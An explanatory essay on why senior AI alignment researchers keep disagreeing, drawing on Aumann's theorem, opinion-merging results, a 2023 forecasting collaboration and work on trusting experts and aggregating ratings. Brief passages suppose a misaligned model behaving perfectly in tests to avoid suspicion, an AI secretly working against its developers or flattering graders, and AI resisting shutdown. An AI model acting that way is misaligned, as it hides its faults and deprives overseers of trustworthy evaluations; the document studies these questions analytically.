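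Schools can also reinterpret a failed prediction. In 2019, according to Transformer, leading AI researchers were still debating whether AI could ever understand human values. Language models now understand them fairly well, having learned from human writing. Matthew Barnett, a researcher who later co-founded the AI company Mechanize, argued in 2023 that this should count against MIRI, which he thought had expected such understanding to be hard to achieve. MIRI's researchers replied that they had always expected a capable AI to understand human values, and that the difficulty was getting it to care about them. The 2013 transcript partly supports them. In it, Yudkowsky said that the AI in his example "totally understood" the difference between smiles and happiness, but he also wrongly expected commercial AI to stay well below human levels of abstraction.

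Barnett and his co-founders have since argued more broadly that nobody can show a theory is wrong if it makes predictions only about superintelligence. The complaint is fair, but it also applies to some optimists. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, the researcher who quit his safety job, thinks alignment is easier than people expected because developers can fail many times and still recover. If developers did recover from many failures, that would fit his view, but it would also fit the view that a later failure will be fatal.

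The two schools could make their dispute easier to test by predicting the results of the same experiment on a stronger model. Before Anthropic repeats the training on ethical advice with a model that can hide much more of its reasoning, Kosoy and Leike could each say how much they expect misbehaviour to fall, and how much a different result would change their minds.

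## Starting assumptions that evidence has not settled

Because they started from different priors, Kosoy and Leike could correctly predict the same result for an experiment and still disagree about what it implied for superintelligence. It is less obvious why such a disagreement should last. Mathematicians and economists have worked out when two people who respect each other's judgment and see the same evidence will end up close together wherever they began, and alignment researchers don't meet some of the conditions.

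### Whether honest people can agree to disagree

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people who follow the rules of probability cannot knowingly disagree if they meet two conditions. They must have a common prior, meaning they would believe the same things if they had the same information. Their estimates must also be common knowledge, so both know the estimates, both know that the other knows them, and so on without end. The result holds even if their private information is completely different.

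Suppose Ana and Ben both start by giving a safety method a 50% chance of working. Each privately runs a test that a working method passes 75% of the time and a faulty one passes 25% of the time. The method passes Ana's test and fails Ben's, so she moves to 75% and he moves to 25%. They then tell each other only their new estimates, without describing the tests. Each can work out the other's result from the estimate alone. The two results cancel out, so both return to 50%. If the method had passed both tests, both would have moved to 90%.

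*Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004) reviews later work that loosens most of Aumann's assumptions without much changing the result. For example, a small chance that two people have misunderstood each other permits only a small disagreement. After giving an estimate, neither person should be able to predict whether the other's next estimate will be higher or lower. Yudkowsky and Christiano clearly fail this test, since anyone who has read them can predict that Christiano's next estimate of the danger will be lower than Yudkowsky's.

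The result depends on the common prior, and Cowen and Hanson think people usually lack one because each person starts out believing that they reason better than others. In one survey, 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. In another, almost half of sociologists expected to become one of the ten leading figures in their field. If two people both start with this confidence, chance differences in how they first learned about a subject can keep them disagreeing indefinitely.

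People criticise others for such self-favouring beliefs, as when a judge sees no problem with hearing a case in which he has an interest. Cowen and Hanson therefore conclude that typical disagreements are dishonest, by which they mean that people break standards they apply to everyone else, not that they lie. Academics who accept the argument still disagree, even with each other. Cowen and Hanson thank Yudkowsky for comments in their paper, so he has known about the argument for more than twenty years.

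Soares's description of his disagreement with Christiano fits this account well. He calls Christiano one of the field's most impressive researchers. But since Soares thinks he is right, he assumes Christiano is making a mistake somewhere, and he expects Christiano to think the same about him. Having examined Christiano's arguments and found them weak only helps Soares's case if he has some reason to trust his own examination more, because Christiano has examined Soares's arguments too.

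Other economists deny that reasonable people must share a prior. In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* (1995), Stephen Morris asked why economists accepted differences in people's tastes but not in their prior probabilities. Faruk Gul argued in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* that on one reading of Aumann's model the prior has no meaning. A prior in this strict sense is what someone would believe before learning anything, a state no alignment researcher has ever been in.

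Hanson (2006) answered that people should ask where their priors came from. Two astronomers might have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. The size of the universe had nothing to do with either astronomer's genes or upbringing. To keep disagreeing, each would have to believe that some special process had tied his own prior, but not his colleague's, to the truth.

This is a strong argument against any part of a researcher's outlook that came from chance, such as whose essays they happened to read first. It is weaker against the part that came from years of watching experiments, because that part rests on evidence, even if the researcher can no longer say what most of it was. Ana and Ben's example shows that such evidence should still count with colleagues who trust the researcher's judgment. Senior researchers probably give each other's estimates less weight than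 they should.

Temperament may also affect who joins the field. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that generally over-pessimistic people are more likely to study catastrophes, and that their work does not necessarily correct their pessimism. Superforecasters who are too optimistic, by contrast, find out when their forecasts fail. This selection of pessimists could help explain why alignment researchers worry more than outsiders, but it doesn't explain why Yudkowsky worries more than Christiano, since both chose to study the danger.

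### How shared evidence brings beliefs together

Differences in priors matter less as evidence accumulates, if people interpret the evidence the same way. The rule for updating on evidence is simplest in odds. A probability of 2% is odds of 1 to 49, and 90% is 9 to 1.

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Each observation multiplies a person's odds by its likelihood ratio, so two people who agree on that ratio shift their log-odds by the same amount. A sceptic who gives the claim a 2% probability has odds of 1 to 49. Reaching 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, takes a combined likelihood ratio of 9 × 49 = 441. If each observation is 1.5 times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, about 15 observations are enough, because 1.5¹⁵ is about 438.

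| Observations, each with a ratio of 1.5 | Someone who starts at 2% | Someone who starts at 50% | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 50% | 48 |
| 5 | 13% | 88% | 75 |
| 10 | 54% | 98% | 44 |
| 15 | 90% | 99.8% | 10 |
| 20 | 98.5% | 99.97% | 1.5 |

The gap between their probabilities grows before it shrinks, even though both people interpret every observation the same way and their odds always differ by a factor of 49. So if two senior researchers' stated probabilities move apart for a few years, that doesn't mean either has misread the evidence.

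Fifteen observations is also an optimistic number, because it assumes that they are independent and all point the same way. Suppose an experiment produces a certain result 60% of the time if the claim is true and 40% of the time if it is false. Getting that result multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 1.5, and not getting it cancels one such gain. Even if the claim is true, five experiments will on average produce three results in its favour and two against, a net gain of one, so the sceptic would need about 75 experiments. Alignment researchers get plenty of data, but tests of the same model are seldom independent of each other.

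In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a more general result about when opinions merge. They considered two people with different priors who see the same endless stream of data. If neither rules out anything the other thinks possible, both should expect their predictions about the rest of the stream to converge. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, describes such people as rational and "not too opinionated". QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* contrasts this result with Aumann's theorem, in which people share a prior but have different information.

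QuantEcon illustrates merging with a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. Before the first flip, a sceptic gives heads an 11% chance and an optimist gives it 89%. After n flips, their predictions differ by 7/(n + 9), regardless of the results. They are ten percentage points apart after 61 flips and one point apart after 691.

Merging fails if someone gives zero probability to what turns out to be true, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero. This probably isn't the problem in alignment, where even the most pessimistic senior researchers don't call success impossible. A more serious difficulty is that Blackwell and Dubins's result is about predictions of future data, such as how a coin will land. Alignment researchers want to know whether a superintelligence would be safe, and today's models provide only indirect evidence about that.

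### When people disagree about what the evidence means

Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz modeled two people who see the same signals but are slightly unsure how to interpret them (*Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, 2016). Both eventually learn how often each signal occurs, but the same frequency can fit more than one state of the world, so their final opinions can still depend on their initial beliefs. An earlier version, *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* (2006), gives the example of experts who had access to the same data but disagreed about whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Those who believed the weapons existed presumably treated contrary reports from inspectors as biased.

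Even slight doubt about what signals mean can leave two people far apart in the long run. Each expects the signals to match their own view of the world and to surprise the other person. Whether they come to agree depends on how the surprised person reacts. Acemoglu and colleagues found that opinions still merge if the probability people give to more extreme surprises falls very quickly, as in a bell curve, but may not if it falls more slowly. Opinions can also come close together for a long time and then separate again as people start to use finer details of the data.

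One example is a university president deciding on a promotion. The candidate's department says that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. Three papers there would impress the president, and five would impress her more. If the candidate had 2,000, the president would start to doubt the department's claim about the journal, and more of the same evidence would stop helping the candidate.

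Well-behaved AI models present a similar problem. Suppose three researchers each think there is a 50% chance that today's alignment methods will keep working on systems smarter than people. They then see five new models behave well in tests, and treat the five results as independent evidence. The numbers in the table are invented, but the opinions resemble ones that researchers hold.

| What the researcher thinks a badly aligned model would do in tests | Chance of good behaviour if the methods will keep working | Chance of good behaviour if they won't | Likelihood ratio | Belief after five models |
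|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip up fairly often | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 88% |
| Behave as well as any other model | 90% | 90% | 1 | 50% |
| Behave perfectly to avoid suspicion | 90% | 100% | 0.9 | 37% |

All three apply the rules of probability correctly. They also largely agree about what will happen next: they would now give the sixth model between an 87% and a 96% chance of behaving well. If more models passed the same tests, the three predictions would move even closer together, but that would not settle what good behaviour shows.

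The researchers at 88% and 37% have moved in opposite directions on the same evidence. Nielsen and Stewart show in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* that evidence pushes two people further apart exactly when its likelihood ratio is below 1 for the person who gave the claim the lower probability and above 1 for the other. In their example, two polling experts give a party a 42% and a 58% chance of winning an election. After learning who won the primaries, they reasonably move to 33% and 67%, because the first thinks the party has chosen its weaker candidate and the second thinks it has chosen the strongest candidate in the race.

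Researchers can investigate some of these ratios directly by training models to have hidden faults and counting how many of the faults the tests catch. If the tests catch nearly all of them, the researcher who got a ratio of 1 should raise it, at least for models of about that ability. But researchers would still disagree about whether such results carry over to stronger systems.

### What a hundred hours of argument changed

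Soares says that when he joined the field, he was optimistic that people could resolve such disagreements by talking, and as late as 2014 he half hoped that closing two people in a room for long enough would work. By his own rough count, he then spent about 100 hours (possibly anywhere from 50 to 200) trying to converge with Christiano, and perhaps another 105 with four people who were then or later at Open Philanthropy, including about 20 with Karnofsky. He tried ordinary argument, facilitated discussion, slow written exchanges and live written debate. He reports that none of these helped resolve old disagreements noticeably faster, and by about 2017 he had largely given up.

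He thinks arguing can be useful. People often told him that he had convinced them of something important, but their views had seldom been as far from his as Christiano's, and he couldn't remember ever doing it on purpose. He also thinks conversations between opponents can produce small changes and expose weak arguments. He advises researchers to write down their views for whoever may find them useful and get on with their own research.

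Soares concluded that the field's established thinkers already agree about most things that are easy to test. If so, they mostly disagree about questions for which evidence is hard to get, ambiguous or not yet available, as the explanation based on priors predicts. This would also help explain why Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for months and found only one clean bet, on the mathematical Olympiad. But this is one participant's account of arguments in which he took a side, and stubbornness could also have kept everyone from changing their minds.

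Readers of his account disagreed about whether it discredits the field. One thought it explained why many machine-learning engineers ignore arguments that AI will be catastrophic. In this reader's view, engineers looking from outside see a field that has argued over basic matters for years, seldom predicts anything others don't also expect, and will carry on however well anyone criticises part of it. The reader accepted that the field is pre-paradigmatic, but took this to mean that later researchers will probably discard more than 80% of its work.

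Another reader replied that people rarely change their opponents' minds in any subject, and quoted the saying that science advances one funeral at a time. A third pointed out that nobody can study human extinction by experiment. Astronomers can use settled physics to judge the danger from asteroids, but researchers have no comparable theory of advanced AI.

Someone else suspected that the arguments were a biased sample. If there were 50 pieces of evidence for doom and 500 against, and a community worried about doom had found 25 of the pieces for it and only 5 of those against, the evidence would look five to one in favour of doom when it was actually ten to one against. Soares's defenders answered that a lopsided collection does not by itself show bias, since it is also easier to find arguments that the Earth is round than that it is flat.

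The engineers' most damaging complaint is that the rival groups' predictions don't differ where anyone can check them. Lasting disagreement is common in good sciences too, but rival scientific theories usually predict different results in some cases that people can observe. If two groups expect the same things for ten years, an outsider has little reason to believe either group's account of what comes afterwards. This gives the outsider reason to be unsure about the danger, but not to think it small.

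### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

The Forecasting Research Institute organised a more systematic attempt in April and May 2023. It recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The 11 people in the concerned group were all specialists, recommended by staff of the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism community. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. Over eight weeks, the participants read, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant spent 31. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg 2025) presents the project as a study of the limits of such collaborations.

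The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's odds were about 333 times the sceptics' at the start and about 208 times at the end, which closed roughly 8% of the gap on the log-odds scale. The discussions don't explain all of this change, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

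The institute found moderate evidence against the idea that people disagreed because they had not listened, since members of each group could summarise the other group's arguments well. One of the best cruxes that would resolve by 2030 was whether independent evaluators would find that AI systems could operate on their own in the outside world, including resisting attempts to shut them down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, a reduction of about 5%.

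Even with an average of 5%, events before 2030 could still change someone's mind. The institute illustrated a useful crux with a concerned participant who starts at 25% and considers an event with a 20% chance of happening. The participant falls to 6.2% if it happens and rises to 29.7% if it doesn't. Because the large change comes from the unlikely outcome, people should usually expect the next few years to leave their disagreement roughly as it was.

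The groups disagreed much less about the distant future. For a wider range of harms over the next thousand years, including the loss of half the population and very low well-being, the sceptics' median estimate was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Much of the original dispute was therefore about timing and extinction. The sceptics expected AI to take longer to far surpass people, and thought killing everyone would remain difficult even for a very advanced system.

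The two groups made these forecasts from different starting points. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often driven less intelligent ones extinct, as humans did to large mammals on most continents. Both observations are true, but it isn't clear how much weight either deserves in predicting the effects of something new. The concerned group also trusted theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help much with forecasting.

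For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. The institute thinks this is mainly because people would assume that colleagues they trust had learned something surprising. Aumann's theorem requires people to treat each other's opinions as evidence in this way, but the participants had just spent eight weeks learning what able people on the other side thought, and their views had hardly changed. They seem to treat a colleague's opinion as evidence mainly when they already trust how that person thinks. If so, a camp could hold its position for years and then shift quickly once a few respected members did.

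Most of the sceptics were general forecasters rather than alignment researchers, so the project did not measure disagreement among senior alignment researchers. Christiano is an optimist by Yudkowsky's standards, but he would have belonged in the concerned group. The results do show that careful people can understand each other's arguments about AI and still barely converge. Soares's recollections are more relevant to disagreement among senior alignment researchers, but they are much less systematic.

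### Which priors experience could settle

*Why They Disagree* (2025) analysed arguments about AI made by leading supporters and critics on the Lex Fridman podcast, and found that the two sides disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts rather than morals. Evidence could in principle settle such disputes, but whether it does depends on when it arrives and on whether the two sides had expected different evidence.

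Some starting assumptions are unsettled only because there has not yet been enough evidence. Views on how fast AI would improve once rested on intuition, and Christiano has greatly changed his since seeing what happened. Many smaller disputes also persist for lack of evidence, including some of the 23% of disagreements about research proposals that came from different expectations about facts. Researchers could test many of those expectations within a year.

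Evidence that would settle other starting assumptions may come too late to be useful. In an early exchange with Yudkowsky on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, Christiano proposed that AI systems should learn from people which plans to avoid, such as those with huge side effects, instead of having researchers solve each such problem in advance. He thought they could at least agree that which problems learning would solve was an empirical question. Yudkowsky mainly worried about whether anyone could test their disagreement "before the mission-critical stage".

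Yudkowsky described two possible results, either of which would leave both him and Christiano with a reason to keep their opinions. If simple learning systems went wrong, Christiano might say that more capable ones would not, and Yudkowsky would be unsure that the world would last long enough to find out. If simple systems learned perfectly, Yudkowsky would say that the test had been too much like the training, while Christiano would consider it a fairly good guide to how a superhuman system would behave. Today's well-behaved models resemble the second case, and the two sides have responded much as Yudkowsky expected.

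Even the arrival of superintelligence might not fully settle how dangerous it had been to build. Suppose one researcher gives a 50% chance of catastrophe and another gives 10%, and humanity survives. That outcome favours the more optimistic estimate by a likelihood ratio of only 1.8, and the pessimist could reasonably say that people had been lucky. To learn more, researchers would have to find out why the system turned out to be safe and whether small changes to its training would have made it dangerous.

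A few disagreements, such as whether to value simple first steps or original ideas, cannot be settled by any experience. Experience also cannot settle a dispute between two theories if every possible observation is equally probable under both, because every likelihood ratio between them is then exactly 1.

Researchers who disagree can ask each other what they could observe, before any catastrophe, that would change their minds by a stated amount. More work might resolve the dispute if both can name something. If neither can, another twenty years of experience will not bring them to agree, however good their judgment is on other questions.

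## How to use the judgment of divided experts

A regulator, a donor or a company's board may have to act before Yudkowsky and Christiano can name anything that would make them agree. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks whether a novice in this position, who cannot judge the subject directly, can have good reason to trust one expert over a rival. The philosopher John Hardwig had called such trust blind, but Goldman thinks novices can sometimes have good reasons for it.

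Goldman distinguishes two senses of "expert". In the weak sense, an expert knows the evidence on a subject and what leading researchers think of that evidence. In the strong sense, an expert also knows many of the right answers. Yudkowsky and Christiano are both clearly experts on alignment in the weak sense. A novice wants to know which of them is an expert in the strong sense, if either is.

### Goldman's five sources of evidence

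A novice can consider the experts' arguments, how many other experts side with each of them, how others rate them, what interests might bias them, and how often they have been right.

Novices can use the experts' arguments directly if they can check the premises. Anyone can look up whether world output is growing by 19% a year, but few people can judge a claim about how neural networks generalise. When novices cannot check the premises, Goldman suggests they watch how the debate goes. If one expert can answer every point and the other often cannot, the first probably knows more. This seldom helps in alignment, where both sides have usually had years to prepare their replies. Goldman also warns that quick, smooth answers may only show practice at debating. It would be better to have people from both camps rate individual critiques, since Cooper and colleagues found that raters with opposite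 views largely agreed on how strong a critique was.

Agreement among experts is weaker evidence if they have influenced one another, and sometimes it adds nothing. Suppose one researcher believes a claim and a second endorses it. If the second endorses 80% of the first's true claims and 40% of the false ones, the likelihood ratio is 2, so the endorsement doubles the odds that the claim is true. If the second endorses 80% of the true claims and 80% of the false ones, the endorsement adds nothing, even though the second researcher rejects a fifth of the claims. Goldman concludes that a small group of reliable, independent experts can outweigh a larger one. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but argues that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general. In alignment, a novice can at least ask whether a researcher who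 agrees with another reached that view before reading the other's work.

Ratings and credentials are mostly another measure of agreement, because an institution certifies people who have mastered the methods and facts it considers basic. That works well for surgeons, but AI alignment researchers have not yet agreed on the basics of their field, so a fellowship or a post at a leading laboratory partly shows which school of thought approved of the candidate.

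Interests can strongly affect what experts conclude. Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of reports sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Leike and Hubinger work for a company that sells AI, while MIRI would have little reason to exist if alignment were easy. Since both sides have an interest, knowing their interests rarely helps in choosing between them. It is more useful when someone speaks against their interest. Hubinger's estimate that the chance of extinction is more than 10% probably doesn't help his employer sell AI, although a reputation for candour might help it recruit.

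Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. Most people today cannot work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day can see for themselves. A novice can therefore recognise an astronomer's skill by checking predictions, without learning astronomy. Goldman adds that success is most impressive when there were countless ways to fail, as in landing a spacecraft on the Moon. By this standard, Christiano's part in inventing a training method that works is much stronger evidence of skill than a yes-or-no bet, but only of skill in training models. There is only one clear-cut bet on takeoff and no track record on superintelligence.

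None of the five sources settles the main dispute. Arguments and track records help most, but mainly on questions about present systems and the speed of progress.

### Whether to split the difference

Philosophers also debate what the experts themselves should do when they disagree. On the equal-weight view, a person should give the opinion of an equally able and well-informed colleague as much weight as their own. If one gives a claim a probability of 0.7 and the other gives it 0.3, both should move to 0.5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the view with two friends who divide a restaurant bill in their heads. One calculates that each person owes $43, and the other gets $45. If they have been equally good at this in the past, neither should stay confident or dismiss the other just for getting a different answer.

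The main rival to the equal-weight view is the steadfast view, which holds that a person can reasonably keep their opinion when a peer disagrees. One defence is that people have insights they cannot fully put into words, as a researcher might after years of watching models train. The usual reply is that a colleague who disagrees has such insights too. *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (Kelly, 2011) argues for a third position, that people should weigh the original evidence along with each other's opinions. Kelly objects that the equal-weight view seems to require every body of evidence to justify exactly one level of confidence, which amounts to saying that there is only one reasonable prior. Hanson and Morris disagreed about much the same question.

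An outsider with no opinion of their own to stick to, and no reason to trust either expert more, can sensibly start halfway between them, but "halfway" can mean different things. If one researcher gives catastrophe a 99% chance and another gives it 10%, the average probability is 54.5%. Averaging on the log-odds scale, which treats the step from 90% to 99% as a large one, gives 77%.

Some decisions do not depend on who is right. Suppose delaying a model's release would do some harm but would prevent a disaster 100 times as harmful, if one were coming. The delay is worthwhile whenever the chance of disaster exceeds 1%, so an optimist at 2% and a pessimist at 50% should both support it. An outsider should look for choices like this before trying to decide whom to believe.

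### One senior or several juniors

Suppose a senior researcher judges research proposals correctly 70% of the time and juniors do so 60% of the time. If the juniors' errors are independent, a majority vote of enough juniors can be right more often than the senior.

| Number of juniors | Accuracy of their majority |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 65% |
| 5 | 68% |
| 7 | 71% |
| 9 | 73% |

The senior's and juniors' votes can also be combined. If everyone's errors are independent, the best rule weights each person's vote by log(p / (1−p)), where p is their accuracy. The senior's vote then counts as much as about 2.1 junior votes, which is enough to overturn a five-to-four split among nine juniors but not a six-to-three one. Under this rule, the ten people together would be right about 78% of the time.

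These gains depend on independence. If the errors of n raters have a correlation of r with one another, averaging their scores reduces random error only as much as averaging this many independent raters would:

effective number of raters = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten raters with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8, independent raters. Adding more people hardly helps, because at this correlation the number can never reach 2.

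The effect of correlation on a majority vote depends on how the errors are linked. Suppose all nine juniors repeat an opinion from the same source, which is right 60% of the time, on half the questions and judge independently on the other half. The correlation is again 0.5, but their majority is right 67% of the time, less often than the senior. Sharing an opinion on only a quarter of the questions would be enough to eliminate their advantage.

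*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) reports what looks like a real case of this. Five language-processing researchers judged each of 45 pairs of research ideas, choosing the one they thought had done better in published tests. The majority was right on 48.9% of the pairs, no better than guessing. Individuals agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, while five people tossing coins would match their own majority 69% of the time. The researchers therefore seem to have agreed somewhat more than chance would explain without being any more accurate. One shared error was that ideas with complicated mathematics often misled them. The 45 pairs came from a difficult subset and are too few for a precise estimate, so the result doesn't show that such researchers have no judgment.

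### Training AI on research that people cannot judge

AI companies that want AI systems to do alignment research also have to rely on work they cannot fully evaluate. In a sequel to his essay *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?*, Joshua Clymer (2025) discusses an objection he attributes to Yudkowsky and John Wentworth, another alignment researcher. The objection is that if people don't know how to do the research, an AI trained on their approval will repeat their mistakes in polished form. Evaluating research is easier than doing it, but perhaps not much easier. Clymer notes that in 2021 people were confused about whether Yudkowsky or Christiano was right about takeoff. AI-written research might read like that debate, full of reasonable points whose correctness nobody can judge.

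He proposes rewarding an AI for how it improves its beliefs instead of for the conclusions it reaches. Human graders would only have to recognise a useful next step, such as running an experiment that could prove the AI wrong, and would not need to know the right answer. He compares them to curling sweepers, who brush the ice to guide a sliding stone but do not place it on the target. Developers could test the method by withholding everything published after 2020 and seeing how much of the next five years' alignment research the AI rediscovers. He thinks developers should defer to the AI if its conclusions are reliably better than people's.

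Clymer accepts that this could fail. The AI must not be secretly working against its developers from the start, and habits it learned on work people can grade must carry over to work they cannot. The AI might instead learn to tell people what they want to hear. One commenter objected that an AI trained to look as if it reasons well will produce work that looks well reasoned, and that distinguishing such work from sound reasoning takes time and expertise. Clymer replied that an AI trained to find subtle mistakes would find them, to the extent that people can identify such mistakes themselves.

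That condition is the weak point, because both men in the 2021 debate already did much of what such graders would reward, such as considering objections and looking for bets, and they still disagreed. Clymer's historical check is more promising because it uses results instead of impressions, but it covers only questions that people have since answered. Bowkis and colleagues suggest another check, using tasks that a specialist can judge but a non-specialist cannot. Non-specialists would evaluate the AI's work with whatever help a proposed method gives them, and comparing their judgments with the specialist's would show whether the help was enough. This works only where specialists agree, so it excludes the questions that divide senior alignment researchers.

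### Three ways to collect ratings

Someone who collects researchers' ratings, whether to award grants or to train an AI, also has to decide what to do when they conflict.

| Method | Explanation of disagreement that favours it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Average all the ratings | Experience adds little and errors are mostly random | The average keeps any error the raters share |
| Send each question to specialists | Researchers are expert in different sub-questions | Compound questions have no specialists |
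| Keep each rating, with the rater's assumptions | Researchers start from different priors | Whoever uses the ratings still has to choose |

Averaging experts' forecasts can work very well. DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked academics to forecast how 15 incentives would affect people's effort on a task. The average forecast was more accurate than 96% of the individual ones. Academic rank and citations did not correlate with accuracy, so giving professors extra weight would not have helped.

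The evidence that specialists forecast better is mixed. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed 53,298 forecasts for 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the relevant field did not help, and more confident forecasters tended to be less accurate. However, UCLA Anderson Review reports that in the Forecasting Collaborative's work, social scientists who had published on a topic made better forecasts about it, while those who only considered themselves experts did not. Perhaps a whole field is too broad a category, and only a record on the exact topic helps. That would support the advice in TASTE to match raters to narrower areas. Teams that included people from several disciplines also did better, so a specialist should probably not work alone.

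It may be better to choose raters by past accuracy than by seniority. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that people who forecast one study well tended to forecast others well, and they recommend giving more weight to forecasters with high accuracy. This would automatically favour senior researchers if accuracy rises with seniority, and would do no harm if it doesn't.

Neither averaging scores nor consulting specialists can resolve a difference in priors. A proposal that four researchers all rate 3 out of 5 has the same average as one that gets 5 from two who trust experiments and 1 from two who don't, although nobody thinks the second proposal is mediocre. A funder who sees all four scores can support the second proposal as a bet that the researchers who trust experiments are right. An AI company could likewise train a model to predict what each school of researchers would say, instead of a blend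 that neither accepts. In alignment, it seems best to average ratings of routine experimental work, consult specialists on narrow technical points, and record the disagreement about anything involving systems far more capable than people.

### A direct test of whether experience helps

Nobody seems to have published a study comparing how well junior and senior alignment researchers predict experiments. Among the closest studies, Wen and colleagues tested 25 researchers with between 2 and 90 publications but did not compare the more experienced with the less experienced, and *SciPredict* (2026) covered the natural sciences rather than alignment. The experts in *SciPredict* correctly predicted about 20% of results overall, but 80% of those they considered most predictable and 5% of those they considered least predictable. A good test should therefore also ask researchers how predictable each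 result is, because experience may help them learn when to trust their own judgment.

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, tested AI models rather than people. In 82% of cases, the best model correctly predicted whether a change would help or hurt, but every model underestimated the size of the effects. Two features of the study would suit a test of researchers. Half the proposed changes were meant to make results worse, so a forecaster who always predicted improvement would not score well. Bansal and colleagues also had two AI models each carry out 66 of the ideas, and 58 gave nearly the same result both times, which suggests that the outcomes depended mostly on the ideas.

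*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) already contains some suitable questions, which ask whether training a given model on a given dataset will significantly increase a given kind of misbehaviour. It covers 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour. Organisers could write new questions in this form about experiments that laboratories have finished but not published.

The test's organisers could recruit people with less than two years in alignment, people with more than ten, and machine-learning engineers from outside the field. Laboratories would supply every experiment they completed in a set period, so that nobody could pick only the surprising ones. Participants would work alone, reading each design and writing down a probability for each possible result. They would also list the topics they had worked on, and the organisers would drop any answer from someone who already knew the result.

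One way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

If seniors' best guesses are right 70% of the time and juniors' 60%, the test would need about 350 independent answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Ten people per group answering the same 35 questions would not be enough, because their errors would probably be correlated.

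Comparing scores by seniority and by topic would help show whether expertise increases with seniority or is specific to certain sub-questions. To look for differing priors, the organisers could ask each participant, before and after revealing the results, how likely the same method is to work on a much more capable model. People who predicted the experiments equally well but still gave very different answers probably started from different assumptions.

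Even a clear win for seniors would show only that they understand current models better. Organisers could repeat the test on each new generation of models to see whether the advantage lasts as systems become more capable. The main practical difficulty may be getting famous researchers to take part, since they have more to lose from a poor score than a student does. Publishing only group averages would make it easier for them to agree.
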